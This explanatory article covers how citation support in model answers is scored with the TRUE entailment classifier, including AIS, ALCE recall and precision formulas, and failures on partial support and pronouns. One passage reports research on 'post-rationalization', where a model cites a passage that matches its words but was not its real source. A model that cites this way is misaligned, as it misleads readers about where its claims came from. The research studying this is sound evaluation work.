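# Scoring citations with the TRUE entailment model, and where it fails on partial support and pronouns

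## What it means for a citation to support a sentence

Many language models now answer questions with citations, which link a sentence to a web page or passage that readers can use to check it. Citation evaluation measures how often these sources support what the model wrote. Researchers usually automate it with an entailment classifier, a model that decides whether one text follows from another. The most common choice is TRUE, which has two known weaknesses. It labels each sentence as either supported or unsupported, even when the source supports only part of it, and it has trouble with sentences whose pronouns refer to something outside the text it receives.

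A short answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use as their opening example, shows what the check involves. In paraphrase, the answer has three sentences:

1. The telescope's purpose is to look into the dusty clouds of gas where stars and planetary systems form. (No citation.)
2. It has taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, and an image of the Pillars of Creation in the Eagle Nebula. (Two citations, to a NASA page and a CNN article.)
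3. Astronomers will also use it to study the next object that enters the solar system from interstellar space. (One citation, to another NASA page.)

The third sentence passes, since the NASA page it cites is about a team's plan to study such an object with Webb. The CNN article supports half of the second sentence, because it covers Webb's new picture of the Pillars of Creation. The second sentence also cites another NASA page, which reports that researchers used Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists. Confirming a planet is different from photographing it, and Liu and colleagues mark this citation as giving no support. The first sentence may well be true, but it has no citation for the reader to check.

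The unit under test, normally one sentence, is a *statement*. The source text to which its citation points is the *cited passage*.

### Why researchers automate the check

People can make these judgments, but slowly. Liu and colleagues hired 34 annotators to examine the answers of four search engines to 1,450 queries each. Annotating an answer with citations took about four minutes, including ratings of fluency and usefulness, and cost $1.00. In total, it took a few hundred hours to evaluate the engines as they were in early 2023. Most answers had a single annotator. On a sample of 250 that three people annotated, pairs of annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether the citations supported a statement.

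Using several raters for every example multiplies the rating time. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had five people judge each text. A practiced rater took an average of 73 seconds for a reply in a conversation and 264 seconds for a news summary, so five raters together spent about 6 minutes on each reply and 22 minutes on each summary.

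Human studies are also hard to repeat. Rashkin and colleagues found that procedures varied from paper to paper and that detailed instructions were unavailable. The choice of raters matters even when instructions are careful. When judging whether conversational answers were supported, their trained raters agreed with one another 89% of the time, but with two experts only 78% of the time. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, still gives non-standard human evaluation as a reason to automate. The two metrics reused most in the surveyed papers, in 33 papers each, are citation recall, roughly the share of statements that their sources support, and citation precision, roughly the share of citations that help. Both are computed with entailment models. A fixed classifier at least applies the same standard in every laboratory, though whether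 that standard is right depends on what people mean by support.

### The "according to" test

The usual standard for human evaluation is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) define a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

The running example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but it is reasonable to say that according to it Harrison was 25, because the reader needs only a subtraction. Support therefore includes what a reader can infer from a source as well as what is written there.

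How much inference to allow is a matter of judgment. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement concerns the theatrical editions. The generic hearer is an idealization, and real raters differ in what they know and how strictly they apply the test.

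In practice, raters make a yes-or-no judgment. They may call a text attributable only if the source supports all of it, so misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail is enough to fail it. If a statement depends on its context, like "He was 25 years old", the AIS test applies to a paraphrase that spells out the missing parts.

### Support, truth and use

A statement can pass the AIS test and be false. If a web page contains a wrong date and a model repeats it with a citation to that page, the source supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, class this as a wrong answer with a correct citation. A true statement with an irrelevant citation fails the test. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth aside and suggest measuring source quality separately. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022)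 also leave truth aside in *TRUE*, the comparison of consistency metrics that gave the classifier its name. They argue that verdicts about the real world depend on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs, so judging a text against its source is a better-defined task.

A passage can also support a sentence without being the model's source for it. Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a document that says the capital is Berlin. The model may take its answer from the document and cite it, or it may answer from what it learned in training and then cite the document because the words match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalization*. The sentence and citation are the same in both cases, so comparing the statement with the passage cannot show which one occurred.

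Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by altering the documents. They copied four words from a sentence the model had written into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the original source in place, and ran the model again. A 7-billion-parameter model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model cited the plot of a Batman television episode for a correct sentence about Heath Ledger playing the Joker. These rates measure how easily a few matching words can move a citation, and are only indirect evidence of how often models post-rationalize in ordinary answers. An entailment check might well reject the citation to the television plot, but it would accept the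 original citation to the article on Ledger regardless of how the model had arrived at the name.

### Entailment as a stand-in for support

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the *hypothesis*, relates to another, the *premise*. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced a well-known collection of such pairs, more than 500,000 in all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) prints three of them that share a premise, in which a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane:

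- The person is outdoors, on a horse: entailment.
- The person is at a diner, ordering an omelette: contradiction.
- The person is training the horse for a competition: neutral, because the premise leaves the matter open.

Entailment in NLI is looser than in logic. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person with ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge would infer from the text that the hypothesis is "most likely true". That person closely resembles the generic hearer in AIS, which is why NLI can stand in for support. People also disagree about entailment, as they do about support. For one hypothesis in the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, about a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella, three of the five labels were neutral, one was entailment and one was contradiction.

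To check a citation, an evaluator makes the cited passage the premise and the generated statement the hypothesis. The order matters because a long article can entail a short sentence, but the sentence will hardly ever entail the article. The evaluator then reduces the three labels to two, counting entailment as supported and both neutral and contradiction as unsupported. The TRUE classifier outputs only these two labels, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported.

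In the Webb answer, the third sentence paired with its NASA page should score 1. The second sentence paired with the CNN article should score 0, because the article doesn't mention the exoplanet image. A page about gardening would also score 0, as would a page that contradicted the sentence.

NLI and support differ in how they treat opinions and small talk. Honovich and colleagues don't count either as factual information, so a reply can mix a personal remark with a supported fact and still be consistent with its source. An NLI model does not exclude them. In one of their examples, the source is a passage on stamp collecting that defines philately as the study of stamps. The reply begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then defines philately correctly. A human judge should ignore the remark and accept the definition, but a classifier may reject the whole reply because nothing in the passage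 bears on what the speaker has heard of. In their analysis of hard cases, personal remarks were the source of difficulty in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies.

Some sentences need no source. Before scoring, Liu and colleagues had annotators remove questions to the user, commands, and the system's remarks about itself. Under their rule, "The moon landing was staged" requires a citation because it is a statement about the external world, but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" does not. Even "The sky is blue" needs a source. Without this filter, an evaluator will give the classifier sentences such as "Would you like to learn more?", which no passage can entail, and count them against the model.

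### Full, partial and no support

Because a yes-or-no verdict hides the difference between half a sentence and none of it, Liu and colleagues had annotators sort each citation into one of three levels:

- **Full support:** the citation backs all of the information in the statement. The NASA page behind the third Webb sentence is an example.
- **Partial support:** the citation backs some of the information, while other parts are missing from it or contradict it.
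- **No support:** the citation backs no part of the statement. The page may be irrelevant, may contradict the statement, or may be close in subject without backing anything, like the NASA page on the confirmed exoplanet.

*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of partial support, the middle level. A model wrote that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but does not include the location. A human assessor called this partial support, and three automatic metrics gave it inconsistent scores. Zhang and colleagues took 12,681 pairs of statement and citation from the data of Liu and colleagues. Human annotators had marked 11% of those pairs as partial support.

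"Partial support" has two senses, and the scoring rules treat them differently. A *partially supported statement* is one whose cited passages, taken together, back some of its content but not all. A *partially supporting citation* is one that backs part of a statement, whether or not other citations back the rest. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names two health benefits of cycling, better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, with one citation for each. The two sources together back the whole sentence, though neither does so alone.

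| Statement | Each citation alone | All citations together |
|---|---|---|
| Webb will study the next interstellar object | One citation, full support | Fully supported |
| Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol | Two citations, each partial | Fully supported |
| Webb has taken the first direct image of an exoplanet and an image of the Pillars of Creation | One partial, one without support | Partially supported |

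The model made no mistake in the cycling case, and Liu and colleagues argue that a score should not penalize a system for combining sources. The exoplanet case includes a claim that no source supports. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the statements in this dataset need several citations for full support, so the cycling pattern was uncommon among the search engines of 2023. It may be more common in systems that write longer sentences from many documents.

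### Two statistics for comparing judges

Researchers test an automatic judge by comparing its output with human labels, usually with two statistics. One is *ROC AUC*, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a supported statement, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. ROC AUC covers every cutoff, so it does not measure how well any particular cutoff works.

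*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each call 70% of statements supported, they will agree 58% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of only about 0.57.

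## The TRUE study and the entailment classifier named after it

TRUE is the name of both a study and an entailment classifier. In the 2022 study, Honovich and colleagues compared twelve automatic ways of checking a text against its source. Google released the classifier, which is used to score citations, in December of that year. The two are easy to confuse because papers that use the classifier cite the study, but the study's published scores are for a different model with different training data.

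### The 2022 study

Before the TRUE study, researchers usually built a consistency metric for one task, such as summarization, and tested it only on that task. They also tended to report how well a metric ranked whole systems, which is little help in judging whether a single verdict is right. Honovich and colleagues gathered 11 existing datasets, about 105,000 examples, in which people had judged whether a text was consistent with its source, and tested the metrics one example at a time. They chose the name TRUE as a homage to GLUE, an earlier collection of language tests, and not as an acronym.

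The datasets cover four tasks: summarizing news articles, replying in a conversation based on a given passage, verifying claims against Wikipedia, and identifying paraphrases. The paraphrase pairs share nearly all their words. In one pair, the source sentence credits Tommy Lee with producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn with playing the drums, and the second sentence swaps their roles.

The original annotators had used different labels, and Honovich and colleagues reduced them all to yes or no. They counted a text as consistent only if all of its factual content is consistent with the source, so one unfaithful sentence fails a whole summary. In the SummEval dataset, three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5, and only summaries that every expert rated 5 count as consistent. A summary with two 5s and a 4 therefore has the same label as one with three 1s. The BEGIN dataset had separate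 labels for contradictions, invented details, off-topic replies and generic replies, and they changed all of these to "inconsistent".

Honovich and colleagues knew that a yes-or-no label discarded information. They argued that a coarse label was more useful while text generators were still at an early stage, because it let researchers share one method across tasks. They noted that finer labels had become useful in machine translation, but only after years of improvement had made coarse ones insufficient. By the same reasoning, the case for a yes-or-no label weakens as generated text gets better.

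### How the metrics compared

Three of the twelve metrics count shared words: BLEU, ROUGE and token F1. Five others (BERTScore, BLEURT, FactCC, BARTScore and CTC) use trained models to score similarity, likelihood or consistency. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers. None of the twelve was a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The remaining three did best:

- An 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), takes the whole source as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis. Its score is the probability of entailment.
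- SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs an NLI model on every pair. It keeps the highest entailment probability for each generated sentence and averages these values.
- Q² picks out spans of the generated text and writes a question that each span answers. It then answers the questions from the source, compares the two sets of answers and averages the results.

The T5 model had an average ROC AUC of 81.5, SummaC 81.4 and Q² 80.7. CTC came next with 79.4, while BARTScore had 72.2 and token F1 had 63.8. An ensemble that averaged the top three methods' scores on each example reached 86.0, which suggests that the three make different mistakes. These averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because the NLI model inside SummaC had trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

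The average for the T5 model hides a wide range:

| Task | Dataset | Examples | Share consistent | Median source length (tokens) | ROC AUC of the ANLI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | FRANK | 671 | 33.2% | 550 | 89.4 |
| Summarization | SummEval | 1,600 | 81.6% | 367 | 80.5 |
| Summarization | MNBM | 2,500 | 10.2% | 287 | 77.9 |
| Summarization | QAGS-CNNDM | 235 | 48.1% | 325 | 82.1 |
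| Summarization | QAGS-XSum | 239 | 48.5% | 339 | 83.8 |
| Dialogue | BEGIN | 836 | 33.7% | 23 | 82.6 |
| Dialogue | Q² dialogues | 1,088 | 57.7% | 21 | 72.7 |
| Dialogue | DialFact | 8,689 | 38.5% | 22 | 77.7 |
| Fact verification | FEVER | 18,209 | 35.1% | 44 | 93.2 |
| Fact verification | VitaminC | 63,054 | 49.9% | 26 | 88.3 |
| Paraphrasing | PAWS | 8,000 | 44.2% | 21 | 86.4 |

ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, but scoring citations requires deciding whether each one is supported. When Honovich and colleagues tuned cutoffs on the test data, which tends to inflate accuracy, the ANLI model classified an average of 74.7% of examples correctly across the nine datasets.

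The order of the top three means little because their confidence intervals overlap. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, recomputed the averages and found 95% intervals of 80.6 to 82.4 for the ANLI model, 80.4 to 82.3 for SummaC and 79.7 to 81.7 for Q². They also beat all three with a much smaller model. In the 2022 results, a smaller T5 trained on ANLI had averaged 76.8, nearly five points below the 11-billion-parameter version. Steen and colleagues reached 83.2 with about 350 million parameters by adapting the training data to dialogue, using the contradiction score as well as the entailment score, and averaging 15 slightly randomized runs. With a single run, their model still reached 82.7. The 2022 ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model to choose now.

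### What the best metrics got wrong

Honovich and colleagues read 180 difficult examples. All three of the best metrics had disagreed with the human label on 80 of them, and one or two had disagreed on the other 100. Many of these apparent errors came from the annotators, who had mislabeled 35 of the 80 examples and 27 of the 100. In a random sample of 100 further examples, 10 labels were wrong. If that rate holds across the datasets, even a flawless metric would not get a perfect score.

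Subtle inconsistencies accounted for 21 of the 180 cases. In one, the source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word that Georges Herpin coined. The generated reply calls "philately" a French word coined by Herpin, and all three metrics misclassified it. In another, police had questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, and the summary changed this to claims that she worked illegally. Texts like these are mostly right but contain one wrong detail, so they should fail under the study's rule. SummaC and Q² average over parts of a text, which can hide a small error. An NLI model that judges the whole text at once should reject such a text, but sometimes accepts it.

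Personal remarks cause the opposite error, as with the reply about stamps, which an NLI model may reject because of its opening words. Steen and colleagues measured this effect with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. They found that the ANLI model tended to give lower scores to replies containing the pronoun "I", while people had no particular tendency to reject those replies. On the Q² dialogues, the correlation was −0.40 for the model and −0.03 for the human labels. On DialFact, it was −0.13 for the model and 0.05 for the labels.

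Honovich and colleagues also sorted examples into six groups by source length and found that the ROC AUC of all three metrics fell once sources exceeded 200 tokens. Even SummaC declined, although its sentence-by-sentence method was meant to cope with long texts. The ANLI model and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens.

Length and task are hard to separate in these data. The longest source outside the summarization datasets has 286 tokens, so the groups with the longest sources contain only news summaries. Part of the decline may come from summaries being harder to judge than short claims.

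### The released classifier

The model that citation evaluations use is Google's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture* (2022), which first appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 7 December 2022. It is also a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, and its weights fill about 45 gigabytes. Its training data combine six datasets:

- SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues that includes the horse and the broken-down airplane.
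- MNLI, which extends the same task to many genres of speech and writing.
- FEVER, whose claims come with Wikipedia evidence that supports them, refutes them or settles nothing.
- SciTail, which pairs statements made from science exam questions with sentences from the web.
- PAWS, the paraphrase pairs with swapped words.
- VitaminC, which pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, where the edit often changes whether the claim holds.

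The 81.5 average that an evaluator might quote to justify the released classifier belongs to a different model, which was trained on ANLI. The released classifier's training data doesn't include ANLI, but it does include FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC, which are also test sets in the study. High scores on those three would partly reflect training on similar examples, so only the other eight of the eleven datasets are a fair test of the classifier. Google's model card gives its training data and input format but no test results.

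To check a statement, the evaluator joins "premise:", the cited passage, "hypothesis:" and the statement, in that order, into one input. T5 produces text for every task, so the verdict is a generated character, "1" or "0". The evaluator can use this character or take the probability the model assigns to "1" as a score between 0 and 1, which allows ranking statements or moving the cutoff.

The classifier generates text, so it can output something other than a verdict. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran it on 6,015 pairs of premise and hypothesis. For 122 of them (2.03%), the output was neither "1" nor "0", and 103 of those outputs were empty. Mody counted only an exact "1" as entailment and so scored these pairs as unsupported, but warned that an empty output is not reliable evidence of missing support. Anyone repeating the test should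 count such outputs separately.

Honovich and colleagues limited the ANLI model's input to 2,048 tokens. Mody raised the limit to 4,096 after finding five passages used as hypotheses that were longer than 2,048 tokens by themselves. Four inputs were still too long, the longest at 47,440 tokens. Mody cut only the premises of these inputs, which can remove the sentence that supports the hypothesis. Scoring the whole set took 419 seconds on one NVIDIA B200 processor, or about 14 pairs per second.

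### From entailment model to AutoAIS

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) brought the classifier into the evaluation of attribution. It describes a method that searches for evidence after a language model has written a passage, then edits the passage to agree with that evidence. The final results relied on human AIS ratings of each sentence, but for use during development the researchers defined an automatic approximation called "auto-AIS". The TRUE team gave them what they describe as a newer version of the NLI model, trained on the same six datasets as the classifier that Google released.

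Their formula takes each sentence *s* of a text *y* and each snippet *e* in the set of evidence *A*:

auto-AIS(*y*, *A*) = average over *s* of [ maximum over *e* of NLI(*e*, *s*) ]

Here NLI(*e*, *s*) is the probability of "1", which the TRUE study had suggested using as the score. If the best snippet for one sentence has a probability of 0.9 and the best for the other has 0.2, the two-sentence text scores 0.55. Gao, Dai and colleagues also rewrote each sentence to stand alone before scoring it.

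In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) adopted the name AutoAIS and simplified the calculation. In their task, a system answers a question and points to one paragraph that should support the answer. They treated the classifier's output as 1 or 0, and a system's score was the share of its answers that received a 1. They kept human ratings as the gold standard and recommended AutoAIS for development, where collecting human ratings after every change would be impractical.

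The ALCE benchmark then made the classifier a standard tool for scoring citations. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used Google's release, cited the study as its source and called the model "TRUE", which is how the classifier got the study's name. To measure citation recall, they join all the passages that a statement cites and run the classifier once on the combined text. Each passage has 100 words and a statement may cite up to three, so the premise can reach about 300 words. The metrics in the 2022 study began to weaken at shorter lengths than that, although the study did not test this classifier.

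The term AutoAIS thus covers calculations that can give different scores for the same sentence. In the cycling example, each of the two sources supports half of the sentence. The RARR formula requires a single snippet to entail the whole sentence, so it should give a score near 0. ALCE should give 1 because it joins the two sources. A paper that reports an AutoAIS score needs to specify how it combined the evidence and whether it used probabilities or verdicts.

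Gao, Yen and colleagues also used the classifier to judge whether an answer covers the right content, with the answer as the premise and short claims from a reference answer as the hypotheses. They labelled 120 such pairs by hand, and the classifier agreed with 80.0% of the labels. The sample is small and comes from a single set of questions, but the comparison directly measures the released model's accuracy.

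### Why a half-supported sentence scores 0

The released classifier merges neutral and contradiction into one label, 0, so the CNN article that supports half of the Webb sentence belongs under 0 with irrelevant and contradicting pages. Even a perfectly accurate classifier with these labels would give all three a 0.

The probability of "1" doesn't solve the problem. Training pushes it towards 0 for any hypothesis that the premise does not fully entail, even if only one detail is unsupported. A value of 0.5 therefore reflects uncertainty about whether the whole statement follows, not half support. A half-supported statement can receive 0.02, or a value near 1 if the classifier misses the unsupported half, as the earlier metrics missed the error about philately.

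The training examples may make this worse. In the versions of the datasets that Honovich and colleagues tested, the median FEVER claim has 8 tokens and the median VitaminC claim has 12. Claims this short seldom combine several facts, so the classifier was probably trained on few sentences like the long, composite ones that language models write.

Restoring the third label would separate contradictions from neutral pairs, but half-supported and irrelevant pairs would usually both remain neutral. Steen and colleagues found that their unmodified three-label model gave an entailment score near 0 to about 2,700 texts that people had judged faithful. The model labelled almost all of these neutral, while nearly all the texts it labelled as contradictions were unfaithful. Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability raised ROC AUC by 1.9 points on average and by 9.1 points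 on DialFact. An evaluator can't make this correction with the TRUE classifier, which has no separate probability for contradiction.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the classifier. *FineRef* (2026), which trains models to correct their own citation errors, follows ALCE's protocol and scores citations with a T5-11B model trained on NLI. *Wyvern* (2026), which presents a system that writes multimodal reports, keeps ALCE-style recall and precision with yes-or-no NLI judgments. One advantage of keeping the old protocol is that new results remain comparable with earlier ones.

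Other papers have moved away from the TRUE model. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AutoAIS as a proxy and uses human labels instead. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) computes its citation scores with a successor, TrueTeacher.

In September 2026, Mody used the TRUE classifier to check whether a set of citation results depended on the model that scored them. The main experiments measured how citations change when a system condenses retrieved documents before a language model answers from them, and Mody scored them with DeBERTa, a smaller NLI model. Mody then rescored the answers to 200 questions with TRUE. For answers to ambiguous factual questions, written from the full documents, citation precision was 0.563 with TRUE and 0.467 with DeBERTa. For answers to questions about research papers,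 written from selected sentences, it was 0.391 with TRUE and 0.461 with DeBERTa. Neither model was consistently stricter, and none of the eight differences that Mody tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Changing the entailment model did not alter the main finding. When the system answered the factual questions from short summaries, its citations had a precision under TRUE of 0.780 against the summaries but only 0.130 against the original documents. The two models often disagreed, however, about the broken text left by a condensing method that deletes individual words. When Mody tested which sentences of a research paper entailed such fragments, TRUE and DeBERTa agreed on only 50.3% of 1,000 decisions.

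## Computing citation recall and citation precision

The usual way to turn the classifier's verdicts into citation recall and citation precision comes from the ALCE benchmark.

In ALCE, a system receives a question and a large collection of passages, and must write an answer whose sentences cite passages by number. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, such as when the US broke away from England, where an answer should mention both the declaration of 1776 and the treaty of 1783. QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears. ELI5 has how and why questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The passages come from Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI and from a web crawl for ELI5. Each passage has 100 words, which is short enough for people to check easily and for several to fit into a model's input.

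### What the classifier receives

The procedure prepares each answer in five steps:

1. Delete everything after the first line break.
2. Split the rest into sentences. In a QAMPARI answer, each item in the list is a statement.
3. Note which passages each sentence cites, keep at most the first three, and remove the citation marks from the sentence.
4. Put "Title:" and the article's title above the text of each cited passage, and join the passages with line breaks.
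5. Run the classifier with the joined text as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis.

The title matters because a 100-word passage may start in the middle of an article and refer to its subject only as "he" or "the film".

The first step keeps only the first paragraph for scoring, because older models often kept writing irrelevant text after they had answered. This can badly distort the scores of models that write several paragraphs or a bulleted list. If the first paragraph is an introduction without citations, the whole answer scores 0 on both measures. This step is therefore the first one to check when reusing the procedure.

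For ordinary prose, the classifier doesn't receive the question or the earlier sentences of the answer. In *run_eli5_eval.py*, a version of the ALCE evaluation script adapted at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the hypothesis is the sentence alone. The script prepends the question only to QAMPARI items, since an item such as a film title is not a claim by itself. The main scoring function has a "decontext" option, described as decontextualizing the output, but never uses it.

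*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out the same limitation in ALCE. In its example, an answer about Newton's first law of motion continues with "It establishes the concept of inertia", and the classifier has to judge that sentence without the earlier text that shows what "It" refers to. Rewriting the sentence beforehand would avoid the problem, but ALCE does not do so.

### The formulas

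Let *s* be a statement, *C* the set of passages it cites, and NLI(premise, hypothesis) the classifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Recall is defined for each statement:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and NLI(all of *C* joined, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

Precision is defined for each citation *c* in *C*, and depends on whether the citation is "irrelevant":

*c* is irrelevant if NLI(*c*, *s*) = 0 and NLI(the rest of *C* joined, *s*) = 1

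precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation is therefore irrelevant only if it fails to support the sentence on its own and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. If two passages each entail the whole sentence, both citations count as precise, although either would have been enough. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources to add credibility, and readers may want more than one for a claim such as medical advice.

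Recall must be 1 for a citation to count as precise because the definition of "irrelevant" misses some citations that don't support the sentence. Suppose a sentence cites two passages about gardening and neither supports it. Removing either one leaves a passage that doesn't entail the sentence, so neither citation meets the definition of "irrelevant", and both would count as precise without the recall requirement.

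### A worked example

An example answer has three sentences and six citations. Sentence 1 cites passages 1 and 2, and passage 1 alone entails it. Sentence 2 cites passage 3, which does not entail it. Sentence 3 cites passages 2, 4 and 5. It needs both 4 and 5, but not 2.

| Sentence | Cited passage | All cited passages joined | This passage alone | The other passages joined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
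| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no need to run | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | no need to run | no need to run | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sentences 1 and 3 are fully supported, so recall is 2/3. Three of the six citations are precise, so precision is 3/6. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.57 here.

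Passage 2 fails twice. In sentence 3, it may support a detail that passages 4 and 5 also contain. If so, a human rater would accept the citation as partial support, but the classifier has no label for that.

Scoring this answer takes 12 runs of the classifier: four for sentence 1, one for sentence 2 and seven for sentence 3. Seven is the most any sentence can need under the limit of three citations.

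### Averages and special cases

The adapted script calculates recall and precision for each answer and then averages over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. In *Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs* (2024), Golany, Galgani and colleagues applied ALCE's method to questions about meeting transcripts but averaged over all sentences. If a one-sentence answer has a recall of 100% and a nine-sentence answer has a recall of 0%, the average over answers is 50% and the average over sentences is 10%.

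If a sentence cites a passage number that doesn't exist, the script gives the sentence a recall of 0 but leaves its citations out of the precision count. An answer with one well-supported sentence and one sentence with an invented citation therefore has a recall of 1/2 and perfect precision. An answer with no citations has a precision of 0. The script skips empty answers, so they don't lower a system's score.

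When every sentence has exactly one valid citation, recall and precision are always equal, so reporting both adds no information. In ALCE's closed-book baseline, for example, the model answers from memory, and a search tool then attaches the best-matching passage to each statement. Recall and precision are both 26.7 on ASQA, 10.0 on QAMPARI and 15.5 on ELI5.

### Sentences as the unit

The choice of unit affects the score even when the facts and sources stay the same. Suppose an answer states four facts and its sources support three of them. Its recall is 3/4 if each fact has its own sentence and citation, but 0 if all four facts are in one sentence. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, object that sentence-level scoring penalizes sentences with several claims too heavily and rewards unnaturally short ones. They score smaller claims instead, which has its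 own difficulties.

Automatic sentence splitting adds some noise. A splitter can treat the "1." at the start of a list item as a sentence, which then counts as an uncited statement with a recall of 0. The Rensselaer version removes these fragments before scoring.

### Sentences that need no citation

ALCE counts every sentence. Models sometimes write sentences that need no source, such as "I'm happy to help", but Gao and colleagues found that almost all the sentences in the models' outputs conveyed information that needed a source.

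But Golany and colleagues judged by hand that 20% of the responses in their meeting data needed no citation. Many of these had no passage to cite because they reported that something was missing from the transcript, for example that the participants had not discussed ideas for the shape of a remote control. The researchers removed such responses before human scoring but had no automatic way to remove them before scoring with the classifier.

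Golany and colleagues give this as one reason why the automatic scores differ from the human ones. For their fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini Pro, recall was 0.68 when scored by human raters and 0.50 when scored automatically. The comparison is rough because the raters saw a sample of 100 queries, while the automatic score covers the full test set. For Gemini Pro without fine-tuning, the automatic recall was higher than the human one, at 0.26 against 0.20. They also used TrueTeacher rather than TRUE.

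Xu and colleagues asked annotators to identify the source of each statement in 1,200 answers from four language models. The annotators traced 87.0% of the statements to the retrieved passages. Another 9.3% followed from earlier parts of the answer, such as a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling. A further 3.1% came from the model's own knowledge, and 0.6% repeated the user's question. Xu and colleagues argue that citation scores should leave out the remaining 13%. Their argument is weaker for facts the model adds from memory, since a reader may want a source for those most of all.

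They also distinguish two ways of scoring the rest. One counts every statement that needs a citation and penalizes those without one. The other counts only statements that have citations, which are all that a user of a commercial search engine can check. The second is easier to automate, but it lets a system improve its score by leaving difficult sentences uncited.

ALCE's precision leaves out uncited sentences, so it means little without recall. In the human ratings of Golany and colleagues, Gemini Ultra had a precision of 0.96 on one test set but a recall of only 0.19, because it seldom gave citations.

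Some evaluations separately count the sentences that need sources. A 2025 score file from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the TREC search evaluations, lists "sentences with citations or requiring citations" next to the total number of sentences. For one system, both counts were 2,077, so scoring only the sentences in the first count would have changed nothing.

### Joining passages or checking them one by one

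ALCE joins the cited passages so that several sources can support a sentence together, as in the cycling example. The ARGUE evaluation framework, which Martin and colleagues compare with ALCE, checks each citation separately, so neither cycling source would pass. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, checks the cited documents together for recall and one at a time for precision, with half a point for partial support.

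Joining passages can also cause errors, because irrelevant text can lead the classifier to label a supported sentence as unsupported. If passage 1 passes the check alone but passages 1 and 2 fail it together, the sentence gets a recall of 0, and the citation to passage 1 also gets a precision of 0. ALCE doesn't detect this error because it skips the single-passage checks when the joined check fails. An evaluator can find such cases by running the single-passage checks on every sentence that fails the joined check.

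Golany and colleagues adapted the method because their citations belong to a whole response rather than to particular sentences. They check each sentence against all the cited parts of the transcript joined together. A citation counts as precise if it is relevant to at least one fully supported sentence. This is more lenient than ALCE, where a passage cited for two sentences is judged once for each.

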